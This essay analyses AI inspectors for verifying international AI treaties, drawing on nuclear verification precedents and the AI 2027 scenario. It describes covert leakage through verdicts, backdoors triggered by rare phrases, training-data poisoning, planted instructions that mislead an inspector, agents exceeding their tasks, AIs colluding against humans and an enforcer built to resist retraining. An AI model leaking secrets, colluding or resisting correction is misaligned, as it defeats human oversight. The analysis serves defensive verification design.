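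Using three clusters creates a further problem when AIs judge the records. If each cluster runs a different AI auditor and each independently makes mistakes on 1% of records, they will disagree on about 3% of them, or about 90 in a sample of 3,000. Under Cankaya's rules, each disagreement would block the verdict and start an investigation. If all three clusters run the same auditor with the same settings, they will agree but make the same mistakes. The states would probably have to accept majority votes or let the auditors answer "unsure".

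### What a verdict can give away

When the auditor has finished, the environment releases a result in a form both states agreed on beforehand. The safest form is a single yes or no for the whole sample. That answer carries at most one bit of information, while the weights of a large model contain about ten trillion bits (some 600 billion numbers of 16 bits each). Even if the inspecting state stole one bit of the model with every verdict and ran a thousand inspections a day, it would need about 27 million years to copy the whole model.

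But one bit can be valuable if the inspecting state chooses what it means. Suppose its engineers have secretly programmed their cluster to crash if the host's files mention plans for an invasion. The host would see what looks like a technical fault, while the inspecting state would learn something its spies might have spent years trying to find out. Cankaya therefore wants the states to agree in advance on how many faults they will tolerate before becoming suspicious, and warns that even a few bits leaked from the evaluation environment could matter.

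The timing of a verdict can carry information too. If the inspecting state's cluster could answer at any of 1,024 different seconds, its choice would convey ten more bits. Rowstron would make every answer take the same time, for example 20 minutes. Cankaya suggests that the host's equipment hold the answers and release them in batches or at random times.

Someone could also extract a secret by asking many questions. They could get a 256-bit password with 256 questions by asking an auditor "Is the first binary digit of the password a one?" and repeating the question for each remaining digit. Rowstron therefore allows only about 40 questions per session and four possible answers: true, false, unsure and error. Each answer carries at most two bits, so a session can leak at most about 80 bits.

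One session would not leak enough to reveal a 256-bit password, but four would. Shorter passwords would be at risk sooner. If an attacker learned 80 bits of a 128-bit password, a small cluster could probably try every possibility for the remaining 48 within days. A treaty would have to limit the total number of questions over its lifetime or require the host to change its passwords between inspections.

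The host could protect itself better by reading the questions in advance and rejecting any that had nothing to do with the treaty. Seeing the questions early would also let the host rehearse, so Baker and colleagues suggest that the states might publish some details of their methods and keep others secret.

A bare "no" would also be of little use to the inspecting state, which would know that the host had broken the treaty but not how. The host would say that the auditor was wrong. Cankaya's design lets the environment identify the suspicious record by its fingerprint. Picking out one record from 3,000 takes about 12 bits, which seems a reasonable amount of information to disclose.

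The two states would then have to find out whether the record shows a violation, a software bug or an innocent experiment. Cankaya leaves this procedure mostly to politicians. Baker and colleagues suggest beginning with a request for clarification. If the answer isn't convincing, the inspecting state could ask for a focused investigation, more intrusive checks in a narrow area, or a temporary shutdown of the data center.

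### Erasing the auditor's memory

By the end of the inspection, the auditor has read the laboratory's requests and possibly parts of the host's code. In Rowstron's system, the auditor keeps none of this after the session ends and starts the next one from the same original copy. This also prevents a hidden instruction in one inspection from affecting later ones.

The host will want proof that the memory is empty. Cankaya describes a test for the chips that do the host's ordinary work, and it should also work on the auditor's computers. An outside device fills the computer's entire memory with random data, then requests randomly chosen pieces of it. If the computer returns them all quickly enough, its memory has no room for anything else. Cankaya estimates that the test takes tens of minutes for the working memory of a group of servers and hours for their storage drives.

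The inspecting state also takes a risk, because its auditor may be one of its best AI models and runs on computers in a rival's building. If the host copied the auditor, it would gain a valuable model and could use it to practice passing inspections. Both states therefore have a reason to want the computers wiped, and the inspecting state has to guard them until that happens.

It could avoid this risk by using a model that anyone can download, but such a model might be less capable. Rowstron faced a similar choice. A small open model could run entirely inside the protected computer, but a stronger one ran on the servers of its owner, which would then see some of the private files. Rowstron expects newer chips to let strong models run inside the protected computer. Two rival states would have to wait for those chips or settle for a weaker auditor, because the host would never send its secrets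 to an American or Chinese AI company.

An auditor that forgets what it saw can't connect an odd experiment in January with a related one in March, which would help a host that splits a forbidden project into small pieces. The later auditor could reread the January records if the host still had to keep them, but it would need a reason to look. The states could let the auditor leave notes on a locked computer inside the environment, although the host might object to a growing file of its secrets, even one kept in its own building.

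Researchers have also proposed using AI systems as discreet intermediaries outside arms control. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (2025), a paper from Google and Google DeepMind, argues that a capable model can replace a trusted third party when two sides want an answer that depends on private information from both. For example, two companies could find out whether their secret projects overlap without showing them to each other. The paper's design limits the model's inputs and outputs and ensures that the model retains no information.

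The paper proposes this arrangement for problems too complex for existing cryptography. Its drawback is that both sides must also trust the model's judgment, whereas a cryptographic protocol protects secrets through mathematics.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), in which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed MAIM, also proposes AI-assisted transparency between rival states. A trustworthy report from an AI auditor inside the data center might keep a state from sabotaging a harmless project by mistake. But MAIM is meant to work between states that have no treaty, and without one the host has little reason to let the auditor in.

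### What organizations have actually tried

In 2024, the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) and the AI company Anthropic tested whether two organizations could evaluate a model without showing each other their secrets. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe the test in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*. Anthropic supplied a model and the institute supplied the questions. The model and the questions went into a secure enclave, which uses confidential computing to hide its contents even from the computer's owner.

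A researcher wrote the evaluation program using fake versions of the model and the data. Both organizations read and approved the program. The enclave then ran it on the real material, sent the results to the researcher and shut down. The process took 28 minutes, and all but 71 seconds went into writing and agreeing on the program.

The "real" material was public, however. The model was GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and the test data was five rows from a biology dataset. The researcher could also see the model's architecture. Trask and colleagues mainly wanted to learn how two organizations could approve a test together, and they did.

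OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes a later test that used real secrets. Singapore's AI safety institute and AVERI, an American nonprofit that works on AI auditing, evaluated Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with unpublished questions. OpenMined says the evaluators couldn't see the model's weights, and Google DeepMind couldn't see the questions or the answers. NIST, the US standards agency, plans to use OpenMined's software for evaluations and to draw on the results for voluntary standards.

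These tests show that the sealed evaluation environment is more than a theory. They are still a long way from an inspection between rival states:

- The participants wanted the test to work, and none of them was trying to cheat.
- The evaluators ran questions that they had prepared. No AI auditor read files and decided what to look at next.
- Neither test checked whether the model was the one that the company used every day, or whether the company had other models that it hadn't declared.
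- The 2024 test relied on NVIDIA and Microsoft to confirm that the enclave was genuine, and the Gemini test ran on Google's own cloud. China would not accept an American company's word in an inspection of American models.

Enclaves are also a weak point. Baker and colleagues cite an Intel report of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's enclaves and related security technology. Ordinary companies can fix such flaws as they appear, but enclaves used to verify a treaty must withstand attacks by governments that may keep the flaws they find secret. For this reason, Cankaya prefers separate clusters that check one another.

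Nuclear arms control offers a closer precedent. Engineers have built devices that measure a warhead's radiation and show inspectors only whether it passed, without revealing its design. Cankaya notes that after three decades of work, the only electronics researchers have produced that rival states both trust are extremely simple chips. An AI auditor, however, needs some of the most complex chips in the world.

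*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Miles Brundage and colleagues, proposes four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies, from an audit of a system over a limited period to continuous checks meant to hold up even if the company is trying to deceive the auditors. A treaty inspection would need at least the highest level. Its designers would also have to assume that the company's own government was helping with the deception, and that the auditors might be spies.

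## Why would a state trust an inspector that its rival built?

In *AI 2027*, the Chinese AI DeepCent-2 secretly admits that it doesn't care about China, and its American counterpart reports this to the White House. Kokotajlo and colleagues ask in a footnote whether the Americans could prove it to China. By then, AIs might have built lie detectors that work very well on humans, so American officials could tell the Chinese about the admission while connected to one. But China wouldn't trust a lie detector built by American AIs, and if Chinese AIs built one instead, they might sabotage it to make the Americans appear to be lying.

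The American device might work perfectly, but China couldn't tell a working device from a rigged one. The Chinese device fails because the AI under suspicion could have helped build it. A state that distrusts its rival's inspector can rely on its own only if it has good reason to trust its own AI.

### Knowing and proving

How much a state needs to trust its rival's inspector depends on what it wants from the inspection. Suppose the United States only wants to know whether China is complying, and sends an American AI into a sealed evaluation environment in a Chinese data center. The United States has to make sure that the records are genuine and that nobody has altered the AI since it left the United States. China only has to be confident that the AI takes no secrets out, and doesn't have to believe its verdict.

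A state can often respond to a violation that it cannot prove to others. If the AI reports a secret training run, the United States can leave the treaty or restart its own projects without anyone else's agreement. A government considering cheating will worry about that response even if the evidence would not convince a neutral judge.

But sometimes a state has to prove what it knows. Allies will want evidence before they impose sanctions. An honest host wants to show that it has kept the rules, but its own inspector's findings are weak evidence of that. The accused government may also be the one that most needs convincing. In *AI 2027*, for example, only China can switch off DeepCent-2, and China believes that DeepCent-2 is loyal. In each case, the states need a verdict from an inspector they both accept.

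A state sometimes doesn't need to trust the inspector, because the inspector can point to evidence that anyone can check, such as a record that doesn't match its fingerprint. Trust matters most when the evidence needs interpretation, for example when a vaccine project might be a weapons project. A treaty would also need an AI's judgment most in these cases.

### What nuclear inspectors learned about rigged equipment

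Nuclear arms controllers have worked for decades on a simpler version of this problem. To confirm that a rival is dismantling a warhead, inspectors have to check that the warhead is real. The device they use measures secret details of the weapon's design, and either state might have rigged the device.

The states therefore need both authentication, to show the inspector that the device's reports are accurate, and certification, to show the host that the device leaks nothing. In *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems*, Vavrek, Zhou and colleagues (2024) add that certification must also show that the device is safe to use near nuclear weapons.

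It's hard to provide both, because a host that examines a device for hidden transmitters also has a chance to alter it. Under New START, American or Russian inspectors who wanted to use their own equipment had to send it to the host country 30 days before an inspection. The host could partly take it apart during an eight-hour examination, with the inspector present, and kept it in its own storage between inspections. This arrangement worked because the devices were simple neutron counters, which inspectors used mainly to confirm that an object was not nuclear.

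Vavrek and colleagues show how a host could rig a more sophisticated device. If the host knows when the inspectors will measure a warhead, it can remove 10% of the warhead's radioactive material and change the software so that the device counts a random 10% of the gamma rays twice during the measurement. The device then registers 99% of the expected radiation (0.9 × 1.1), which is easy to mistake for a normal reading. After ten such inspections, the host has kept as much radioactive material as one warhead contains.

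To catch tampering, the inspector runs the device through a secret series of random settings before handing it over and records the output. When the device comes back, the inspector repeats the series and looks for differences too large to be random noise. The method detected both kinds of tampering that the researchers tried, but they still call authentication an open problem.

A state could do much the same with an AI inspector by asking it the same questions before and after the trip or by checking a fingerprint of its weights. But this reassures only the state that built the AI, because the other state has never had a version it trusted to compare it with.

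#### A box that both sides trust

Warhead inspectors mostly address the host's fears with an information barrier, which both states then have to trust. *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) describes this barrier as a layer of electronics or software that hides the raw measurements and shows the inspector only "pass" or "fail".

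The United Kingdom and Norway began to develop one together in 2007. According to NORSAR (2012), a Norwegian research institute, they wanted it to be robust, simple and fairly cheap. The UK government's *UK arms control verification programme* says that both parties need full trust and confidence in such a system. The two teams designed theirs to recognize cobalt-60, a radioactive material that isn't used in the cores of real warheads, so they could discuss every detail freely.

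Britain and Norway also rehearsed inspections. A presentation on the website of Japan's atomic energy agency, JAEA (2016), describes how Norway played a nuclear-armed country called Torland in 2008 and 2009, while Britain played inspectors from Luvania, which had no nuclear weapons. They swapped roles in 2010. This was a sensible way to learn what the other side worries about, and two AI powers could copy it cheaply by each designing an inspection and then hosting it.

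The project also shows how slow joint construction can be. According to the NPT Review Conference's *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015), work on the barrier continued throughout 2010–2015, even though the two countries are allies, no real warhead was at stake, and the device only had to recognize a radioactive source.

Other researchers have tried to make the equipment so simple that neither state could hide anything in it. *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (Kütt and Glaser, 2019) describes a prototype built around the 6502, a 1970s processor with only about 4,200 transistors. The processor's designers had no idea anyone would use it to inspect warheads, so they had no reason to build in a back door for that purpose.

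*Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (Kowitt, Moore and colleagues, 2026) describes a device with no processor. It consists of about 500 ordinary electronic parts, each roughly a centimeter across, which inspectors can X-ray or cut open. The sensitive signal passes through only 15 of them. In tests, the device distinguished highly enriched uranium, standing in for a real warhead, from depleted uranium, standing in for a fake. Kowitt and colleagues still warn that someone could swap in a malicious part at the factory or during shipping, and they leave the detector and cables for future work.

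#### Checks that never measure the secret

An information barrier collects sensitive information and then hides it. In 2014, Glaser, Barak and Goldston proposed a zero-knowledge check for warheads instead. FAS's *Seeking Verifiable Destruction of Nuclear Warheads* quotes them describing a design in which sensitive information "is never measured and so does not need to be hidden".

As a simplified example, suppose 600 neutrons would pass through a real warhead and reach a detector, and the host wants to keep that number secret.

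1. The host secretly loads two detectors with 400 counts each. A real warhead will bring the total to 1,000, a number that both states have agreed on.
2. The inspector decides at random which detector to use on the suspect object and which to use on a warhead that both states accept as real.
3. If both detectors show 1,000, the objects match. The inspector has learned nothing about the 600.

A fake that let 700 neutrons through would show 1,100. The host could cheat by loading one detector with 300 for the fake, but the inspector has a 50% chance of using that detector on the real warhead, which would then show only 900. After ten rounds, the host's chance of escaping detection would be 1 in 1,024. *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016) describes equipment that compares objects this way.

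All these devices are easier to trust because they do so little. They count particles or compare two objects, and people decide beforehand what the result means. An AI inspector is useful because it can interpret ambiguous evidence, so limiting it in the same way would remove most of the reason for having one.

#### China's AI warhead inspector

China has designed a neural network for inspecting warheads. Lyu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Verification Technical Scheme for Deep Learning Algorithm*, point out that existing zero-knowledge checks need a reference warhead, which may itself leak secrets, and that they work only on warheads of the same design. Their network is trained on simulated measurements and is meant to recognize a real warhead from the results of a randomized check, without a reference warhead.

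Digital Watch's *China creates AI to detect real nuclear warheads* reports that the researchers have so far only trained the AI, and still need to win the Chinese military's approval and persuade skeptical countries such as the United States. Persuading them may be difficult because, as The Star's *China unveils world’s first AI nuke inspector* (2025) reports, the researchers say they can't disclose specific data about warheads and their components. American officials would have to accept a Chinese network's verdicts without knowing exactly what data it was trained on. They could test it on American warheads, but that would not show how it would classify a Chinese fake.

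### Can both states inspect an AI down to the byte?

Software may be easier to trust than people. In the Lawfare article *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) argues that all parties can inspect code "down to the byte" and prove that it does its job correctly, which nobody can do with a human inspector. Programmers can also design code that doesn't remember or transmit anything beyond what the job requires.

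This is convincing for a program that adds up the operations in a training run. Such a program might be a few hundred lines long, and engineers from both countries could read every line. They could also read the ordinary code that feeds records into an AI inspector's model and runs the calculations, but the model's judgment comes from its weights. Someone who read one weight a second would need about 19,000 years to finish 600 billion of them, and would still not know how the model would judge a suspicious record. OpenAI, quoted by Kokotajlo and colleagues, says that making such a model is more like training a dog than like ordinary programming.

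The two states can still inspect the bytes to confirm that they have the same model and that nobody has changed it. They can also check the equipment around the model, which limits its answers and wipes its memory. Harack's argument therefore applies fairly well to certification, since the host can rely on that equipment rather than on the AI's discretion. It doesn't apply to whether the verdict is correct, and Harack makes the argument about code, not specifically about neural networks.

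A rigged AI could use its one-word verdict to send a message out of the locked room. In the other ending of *AI 2027*, the American government lets copies of Agent-5 handle secrets on extra-secure computers, after special training to keep them secret. But Agent-5 has built in subtle loopholes that let the copies pass anything useful to the rest of Agent-5.

Testing can't rule this out either. *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (2026) distinguishes three results. An auditor might find a leak, estimate how often leaks occur, or certify that leaks stay within an agreed limit for every permitted prompt. Only the last would satisfy a nervous host, and it requires a complete check.

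Suppose China tests an American inspector on three million randomly chosen records and finds no leak. It can then be about 95% confident that fewer than one in a million records of that kind would cause a leak. But an American engineer who wanted to plant a leak would have it triggered by a rare phrase that random tests would almost never include. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible phrases of 20 tokens, so China can't try them all. The paper identifies some restricted kinds of models that can feasibly be checked completely, and others for which this is hard. Two states might agree to use a kind that can be checked completely if it were good enough for the job.

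It is also unclear whether an AI could attach a proof to its verdict. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) looks at cases where an AI has to convince someone who can't see its data, such as an employer who wants to know whether a worker is fit for duty. Ideally, checking the proof would take much less work than the AI's original task and reveal nothing except that the claim is true. But earlier research has found limits on such quick checks when the task depends on outside resources, even if privacy doesn't matter. An inspector that had to consult biologists or laboratory results to judge a suspected weapons project might well run into those limits.

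Even so, an AI has an advantage over a human inspector, who can't return to their state of mind before they accused the host. If the host disputes an AI's verdict, the two states can restore the same copy of the AI, give it the same records, and watch it decide again. They can also change one detail at a time to find out what the verdict depended on.

### Four ways to make an inspector more acceptable

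#### Build it together

American and Chinese engineers could choose the training data together and watch the whole training process, so neither side would have to accept a finished product from the other. The engineers could also train the AI to recognize harmless stand-ins for violations, much as Britain and Norway used cobalt-60 in place of weapons material. An AI trained this way might do worse on real violations.

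Even if the two states built the inspector together, their engineers would still be unable to read the finished model. If one side slipped in misleading training data, the other might not notice. Sheshadri and colleagues used documents about a fictional AI to teach models hidden behaviors. Each side would also learn how the other trains its models. And if the two countries' AIs did most of the engineering, as with Consensus-1 in *AI 2027*, the humans would have to trust those AIs as well as the inspector they built.

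#### Find a neutral builder

A third country or an international body could supply the AI. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* gives Gemma as an example of a model that could mediate between two parties that distrust each other. But Google built Gemma, so China probably wouldn't see it as neutral.

Leading models come mostly from the United States and China, so a neutral builder might have to start from one of theirs or offer a weaker one. Its engineers would also become obvious targets for both countries' spies. A neutral builder would probably do better at tasks that need less capability, such as running the equipment and choosing the sample.

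#### Use an older or smaller model

The argument for the 6502 also works for AI. A company that released a model years before anyone negotiated a treaty had little reason to plant a flaw that would help its government cheat. If the model is public, researchers in many countries have also had time to look for flaws.

But an old model is much more complex than an old chip. The largest version of GPT-2, from 2019, has about 1.5 billion weights, or more than 350,000 for each transistor in a 6502. An old model would also have to judge much more capable ones. In *AI 2027*, Agent-2 eventually does most of the monitoring of Agent-5, and it is hopelessly outclassed. A host could also download a public model and practice fooling it for as long as it liked. An old model might be able to tell whether chips are training a model, but it probably couldn't uncover a disguised weapons project.

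#### Open the training records

The builder could publish the data and code used to train the AI. If the builder also recorded fingerprints during training, the other state could rerun parts of the process to confirm that the published data and code produced the inspector. This would rule out a secret final round of training that made the AI favor the builder's country.

Publishing training data doesn't show that the data is harmless. If it contained ten trillion words, a full-time reader at 250 words a minute would need over 300,000 years to read it all. In practice each state would ask its own AI to look for anything suspicious, and would then have to trust that AI. Some records also can't be public. An inspector that recognizes bioweapons research has probably learned from data on dangerous biology, just as China's warhead inspector depends on data that its builders won't release. *Safety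 of AI needs proof, not promises*, an article by Dong, a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, calls for independent checks that don't expose weights or trade secrets. That would rule out full publication, and it suggests that openness would be hard to win support for in China as well as in the United States.

### Two inspectors

Each state could bring its own inspector, so they wouldn't have to agree on one. Suppose each AI catches 80% of violations and wrongly accuses 5% of honest hosts, and the two make their mistakes independently. The combined rates then depend on how the treaty resolves disagreements between them.

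If either alarm is enough, the two AIs together catch 96% of violations (1 − 0.2 × 0.2) but accuse 9.75% of honest hosts (1 − 0.95 × 0.95). If the treaty requires both alarms, they catch only 64% of violations (0.8 × 0.8) but accuse just 0.25% of honest hosts (0.05 × 0.05). The last column of the table assumes that one in ten inspected hosts is cheating.

| Rule | Violations caught | Honest hosts accused | Share of accusations that are correct |
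|---|---|---|---|
| One inspector | 80% | 5% | 64% |
| Either alarm is enough | 96% | 9.75% | 52% |
| Both must raise an alarm | 64% | 0.25% | 97% |

A treaty could use both rules. A single alarm would be enough to justify a closer look, such as a larger sample or a visit. A formal accusation would require both alarms, because the accusing state has to prove its case.

This calculation assumes that mistakes are accidental, but each government has an interest in the result. Requiring both alarms will catch no violations if the host's AI has secret instructions to clear its own country, and accepting either alarm will flag every case if the rival's AI has instructions to accuse. The states could guard against this by mixing known violations into the sample. An honest AI would find about 40 out of 50, so finding only 10 would reveal the cheating. But a dishonest AI could pass this test if it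 found the planted cases and missed only violations that carried a secret mark. In *AI 2027*, the fake interpretability tool that Agent-5 builds similarly passes every test.

A neutral third AI could break ties. If all three AIs were equally accurate and made errors independently, requiring two alarms out of three would catch 89.6% of violations and accuse 0.7% of honest hosts, compared with 80% and 5% for a single inspector. But if each country's AI always favored its own country, the neutral AI would decide every case alone and the rates would return to 80% and 5%, so the states would still need a neutral builder.

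#### When two inspectors make the same mistakes

The second inspector also adds less if the two AIs learned from the same material. American and Chinese companies both train on text from the internet, and one company may train its model on answers from another company's model. If half of each AI's misses were on disguises that fool both, accepting either alarm would catch about 89% of violations instead of 96%. If half of their false alarms were also shared, requiring both alarms would accuse about 2.6% of honest hosts, ten times as many as before.

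A cheating host would look for disguises that fool both its own AI inspector and its rival's. It could experiment freely on its own AI, and the more similar the two were, the more often a disguise that fooled one would also fool the other. Building the two inspectors in different ways would therefore help, even if it made each one slightly worse. Before signing an agreement, the countries could measure how much the AIs' failures overlap by giving both the same planted violations and counting how often they missed the same ones.

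The AIs of two rival countries might also cooperate with each other. In both endings of *AI 2027*, the American and Chinese AIs make a deal without the knowledge of at least one government. In the ending where humanity loses control, the two AIs agree to support each other against the humans, even though their goals differ somewhat.

Keeping the inspectors apart would make it harder for them to strike a deal with each other. Even the isolated copies of Agent-4, which are the same model, can't keep a shared lie consistent, and two different AIs with no contact would probably find it harder still. This is speculation about AIs far more capable than today's, but separating the inspectors has little downside, and the states would want to do it anyway so that the inspectors' mistakes stay independent.

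### Do today's models stick to the task?

An AI inspector that exceeded its instructions would cause a diplomatic incident, just as a human inspector would by leaving the agreed area. The host would have no way to know whether its rival had ordered the AI to do it.

In 2026, AI companies disclosed that some of their agents had gone beyond their assigned tasks during tests and interfered with computers outside the test environment. Some did this while looking for a way to succeed at the task, though nobody had told them to attack anything. In simulated tests, models have also taken harmful steps that nobody asked for. Nobody has yet used a model to run a treaty inspection, so we don't know how often one would misbehave there. But the incidents and tests suggest that instructing a model to examine only certain files isn't a dependable safeguard.

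The host could also mislead the AI with the kind of hidden instructions that Rowstron warns about. It might plant a comment telling the AI to look in a directory outside the agreed area, then accuse the inspecting state of spying. An investigation might establish who planted the comment, but only after the inspection had broken down.

The inspecting state should therefore give the AI as little freedom as the job allows. The AI can work on copies of the records, with no network connection and no way to change anything, and a simple program can check each file against a list before fetching it. These limits reduce the damage the AI could do by disobeying, but they make it less useful, because an AI that can't follow an unexpected lead is closer to the fixed programs it was supposed to improve on.

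An AI inspector can also stay within its bounds and still judge badly. In tests by Treutlein and colleagues, an AI auditor followed its instructions but lost its evidence against two of three saboteurs when it summarized its findings. For now, a state that uses an AI inspector for its own information should have people check the important findings. It would be asking a lot of a rival to accept those findings as proof.

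### Is any inspector free of trust?

Some advocates of AI verification hope for a system in which neither state has to trust the other. Friedman considers that a category error. He points out that the parties must take some things on faith, such as the first declarations, and that monitoring can only show whether a state has broken an agreed rule. It can't give either state a reason to keep accepting the agreement as technology, leaders and relative power change. According to Friedman, even *AI 2040* puts the chance that its agreement would collapse or be seriously impaired within ten years at about 48%.

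This is a good argument against the word "trustless", but not against AI inspectors. A treaty can be worth having if it reduces how much the parties take on faith. Friedman himself favors narrow obligations, limited inspections and outside settlement of disputes, and an AI inspector could fit such an arrangement.

Algorism's *What Plan A Cannot Verify*, an essay drafted with several AI systems, places the problem with the people who receive the evidence. Someone has to decide whether an odd reading is an accounting error or a secret project. The essay notes that in many of the failures imagined in *AI 2040*, the monitoring works but officials explain the warnings away. Incentives can make deliberate cheating unprofitable, but they don't stop people from interpreting ambiguous evidence to suit themselves.

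In *AI 2027*, for example, OpenBrain's oversight committee sees the warnings about Agent-4, and in one ending it votes to carry on. A better inspector would have given the committee stronger evidence, but the members who wanted to beat China could still have voted to continue. As a remedy, the essay proposes a code of conduct under which leaders are expected to be truthful, take responsibility and repair their mistakes. That seems too weak, because a government that can explain away an alarm could also explain away the code. A rule that made some consequences automatic would be stronger, but a false alarm would then cause a crisis.

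Both objections have always applied to human inspectors too. Saddam Hussein's suspicion of UN inspectors had some basis, since American officials acknowledged in 1999 that US intelligence agents had worked undercover on the inspection teams in Iraq. States have accepted inspections despite such risks when they expected to gain more than they lost. It would be unreasonable to demand that an AI inspector be beyond suspicion.

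Human inspectors still have some advantages over AI. A spy on an inspection team can betray only what they see in a few buildings, whereas a hidden flaw in an AI inspector would be present in every data center at once. States also have long experience of how human inspectors behave and what governments ask of them, but very little experience of AI inspectors. States could keep people involved at first. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* argues that more physical access can often substitute for technology that isn't ready, so more human visits could make up for a limited AI role.

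States have also disagreed about how much uncertainty to accept, even with human inspectors. Daley (2026) recalls in *Proving the Negative* that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year under a complete ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Seismographs couldn't always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, but inspections created opportunities for spying. Neither number came from a technical calculation. Instead of a complete ban, the two countries signed a treaty that year that didn't cover underground tests.

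Better AI could make this kind of disagreement worse. Daley describes a loop in which a host fears what its rival's AI might infer from harmless-looking data, so it provides less. The inspecting state becomes less certain and asks for more access, which makes the host more fearful. His main remedy is to design inspections so that the host can check what the inspector collected, kept and disclosed. He adds that this can't limit what a rival's intelligence agencies work out from other sources.

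Warhead inspections can't provide certainty either. According to an article on verifying disarmament available from NTI, an American nonprofit, inspectors may be able to identify a fake warhead with fairly high confidence, but they can't prove that one is real without opening it and exposing its design. The parties would still have to accept some uncertainty with an AI inspector.

Rival states could at least agree on how uncertain an AI inspector's findings are. Daley points to the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades developing and testing methods that later became part of the verification system for the nuclear test ban. He wants a much faster version for AI. American and Chinese scientists could test their inspectors on the same set of planted violations and innocent records, and publish how often each was right. China would still have no reason to accept an American AI's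 findings on trust. But if Chinese scientists had watched that AI raise only two false alarms in a thousand trials, their government would find it harder to dismiss the next alarm as an American trick.

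## Could a jointly built AI enforce the treaty itself?

However well two countries test their inspectors, they will still have two AIs and two governments arguing over the results. Both endings of *AI 2027* avoid this by replacing the two countries' AIs with a single new one, Consensus-1, which the American and Chinese superintelligences design together to enforce the treaty. It would run on the chips behind both countries' data centers, factories and weapons, and would not let either government use them to break the agreement.

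### Replacing the chips in step

The hopeful ending describes the procedure in the most detail. In July 2028, Safer-4 and DeepCent-2 settle on this plan:

1. They design Consensus-1 so that its duty to enforce the treaty outranks any later order and any attempt to retrain it.
2. They design chips that can run only this AI and that show whether anyone has tampered with them.
3. Chip factories switch to making the new chips.
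4. Each country replaces its old chips in stages, on a schedule that lets both finish at about the same time. They check each other's progress with ordinary monitoring.
5. Once a large majority of the chips on both sides run Consensus-1, a government that wanted to attack the other country would first have to win a civil war against its own machines.

The whole replacement takes several months. In October the new chips are still a minority, though a significant one.

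In Appendix P of the scenario, Kokotajlo and colleagues argue that this removes the need for trust or goodwill. Unlike a government that leaves an ordinary treaty, a government that left this one would lose the infrastructure it had already converted, which would join the other side. If the replacement were 30% complete, for example, the defector would have to fight the 30% of its own infrastructure that runs the new AI as well as all of its rival's infrastructure.

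They make a similar argument about hidden data centers. Either country could easily keep a few that run forbidden AI. But once most of a country's infrastructure runs on the new chips, that infrastructure is required to search for the hidden sites and expose them.

An AI that helped run the country could find hidden sites much more easily than inspectors searching from outside. A foreign analyst has to estimate a site's electricity use from its cooling units, while an AI that ran the national grid would have the meter readings. To hide a site, the government would have to keep it off the grid, pay for it outside the banking system, and conceal it from the AI that did most of the government's other work. But in the first months, Consensus-1 would run too little of the country to notice much, so a government that wanted to hide chips would do it then.

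### When would early defection still pay?

The 30% example leaves out how strong the two countries were to begin with. *AI 2027* gives no formula for this, so this report's calculation assumes that a country's power is proportional to its AI hardware.

Suppose the defector starts with *k* times as much hardware as its rival, and each country has replaced a share *r* of its chips. If the rival's hardware counts as 1, the defector still commands (1 − *r*)*k*. Against it stand its own converted chips, *rk*, and everything its rival has. Defection is outmatched if:

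*rk* + 1 > (1 − *r*)*k*, which means *r* > (*k* − 1) / (2*k*)

The claim in Appendix P holds easily for equal powers. At 30% replacement, the defector has 0.7 against 1.3, and any replacement at all is enough to outmatch it. But a country with a fivefold lead in computing power would still win at 30%, with 3.5 against 2.5. In the story, OpenBrain has that lead over DeepCent in December 2027, so the United States would have to replace more than 40% of its chips before breaking the treaty became a losing move.

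| Defector's hardware compared with its rival's | Defector against everyone else at 30% | Share at which defection fails | Same, if the defector first disables half of its new chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.7 against 1.3 | Any | Any |
| Twice as much | 1.4 against 1.6 | Over 25% | Over 33% |
| Five times as much | 3.5 against 2.5 | Over 40% | Over 53% |
| Ten times as much | 7 against 4 | Over 45% | Over 60% |

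The required share never rises above one half, no matter how large the lead is, so the two AIs in the story can rely on a supermajority of the chips and don't need to track down every one.

They might want more than a bare majority because the new chips are on the defector's soil, where its army could cut the power to a data center before Consensus-1 had time to resist. If the army disabled half of the new chips this way, the share that is enough against any lead would rise from one half to two thirds (see the last column of the table).

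The assumption about power is crude, since China's nuclear missiles might deter an American attack whatever China's share of the world's chips. The quality of the AI matters too. If the defector's remaining old chips ran an AI twice as effective as everyone else's, even equal powers would have to replace a third of their hardware to be safe.

Kokotajlo and colleagues suggest replacing the most important chips first, so that a country would have much to lose by defecting even early in the process. If a fifth of a country's chips controlled half of its weapons, replacing that fifth would matter far more than replacing a less important fifth.

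The stronger country could also convert its chips first. In the formula, only the share that the defector has converted matters, because all of its rival's hardware opposes it, converted or not. The United States could therefore convert 40% of its chips before China converted any, and China would still have only 1 against 5 if it attacked. Under the schedule in *AI 2027*, for a period after signing, when it had converted only a few of its chips, the United States could still win by defecting. China would be no worse off during that period than before the treaty, when the United States had converted nothing, but it wouldn't yet have the security the treaty was meant to provide.

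That period could be long without superintelligences to run the factories. Suppose the world's stock of AI chips doubles every year, every new chip can run only Consensus-1, and nobody scraps the old ones. The new chips would make up 40% of the total after about nine months and two thirds after about nineteen. Until then, the treaty would depend on the kinds of inspection that Consensus-1 was meant to make unnecessary.

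### A design that has to work the first time

According to *AI 2027*, an AI like this would be easy to build once companies can control a superintelligence, but a company can retrain its own model when it finds a flaw. In the story, OpenBrain gets its first trustworthy model, Safer-2, by training many misaligned ones, reading their thoughts and changing the training until the problems go away. Consensus-1 would resist that kind of correction because it would put its duty to the treaty above accepting retraining. The designers could test it on isolated machines beforehand, but they would have to find every serious flaw before the new chips replaced the old ones.

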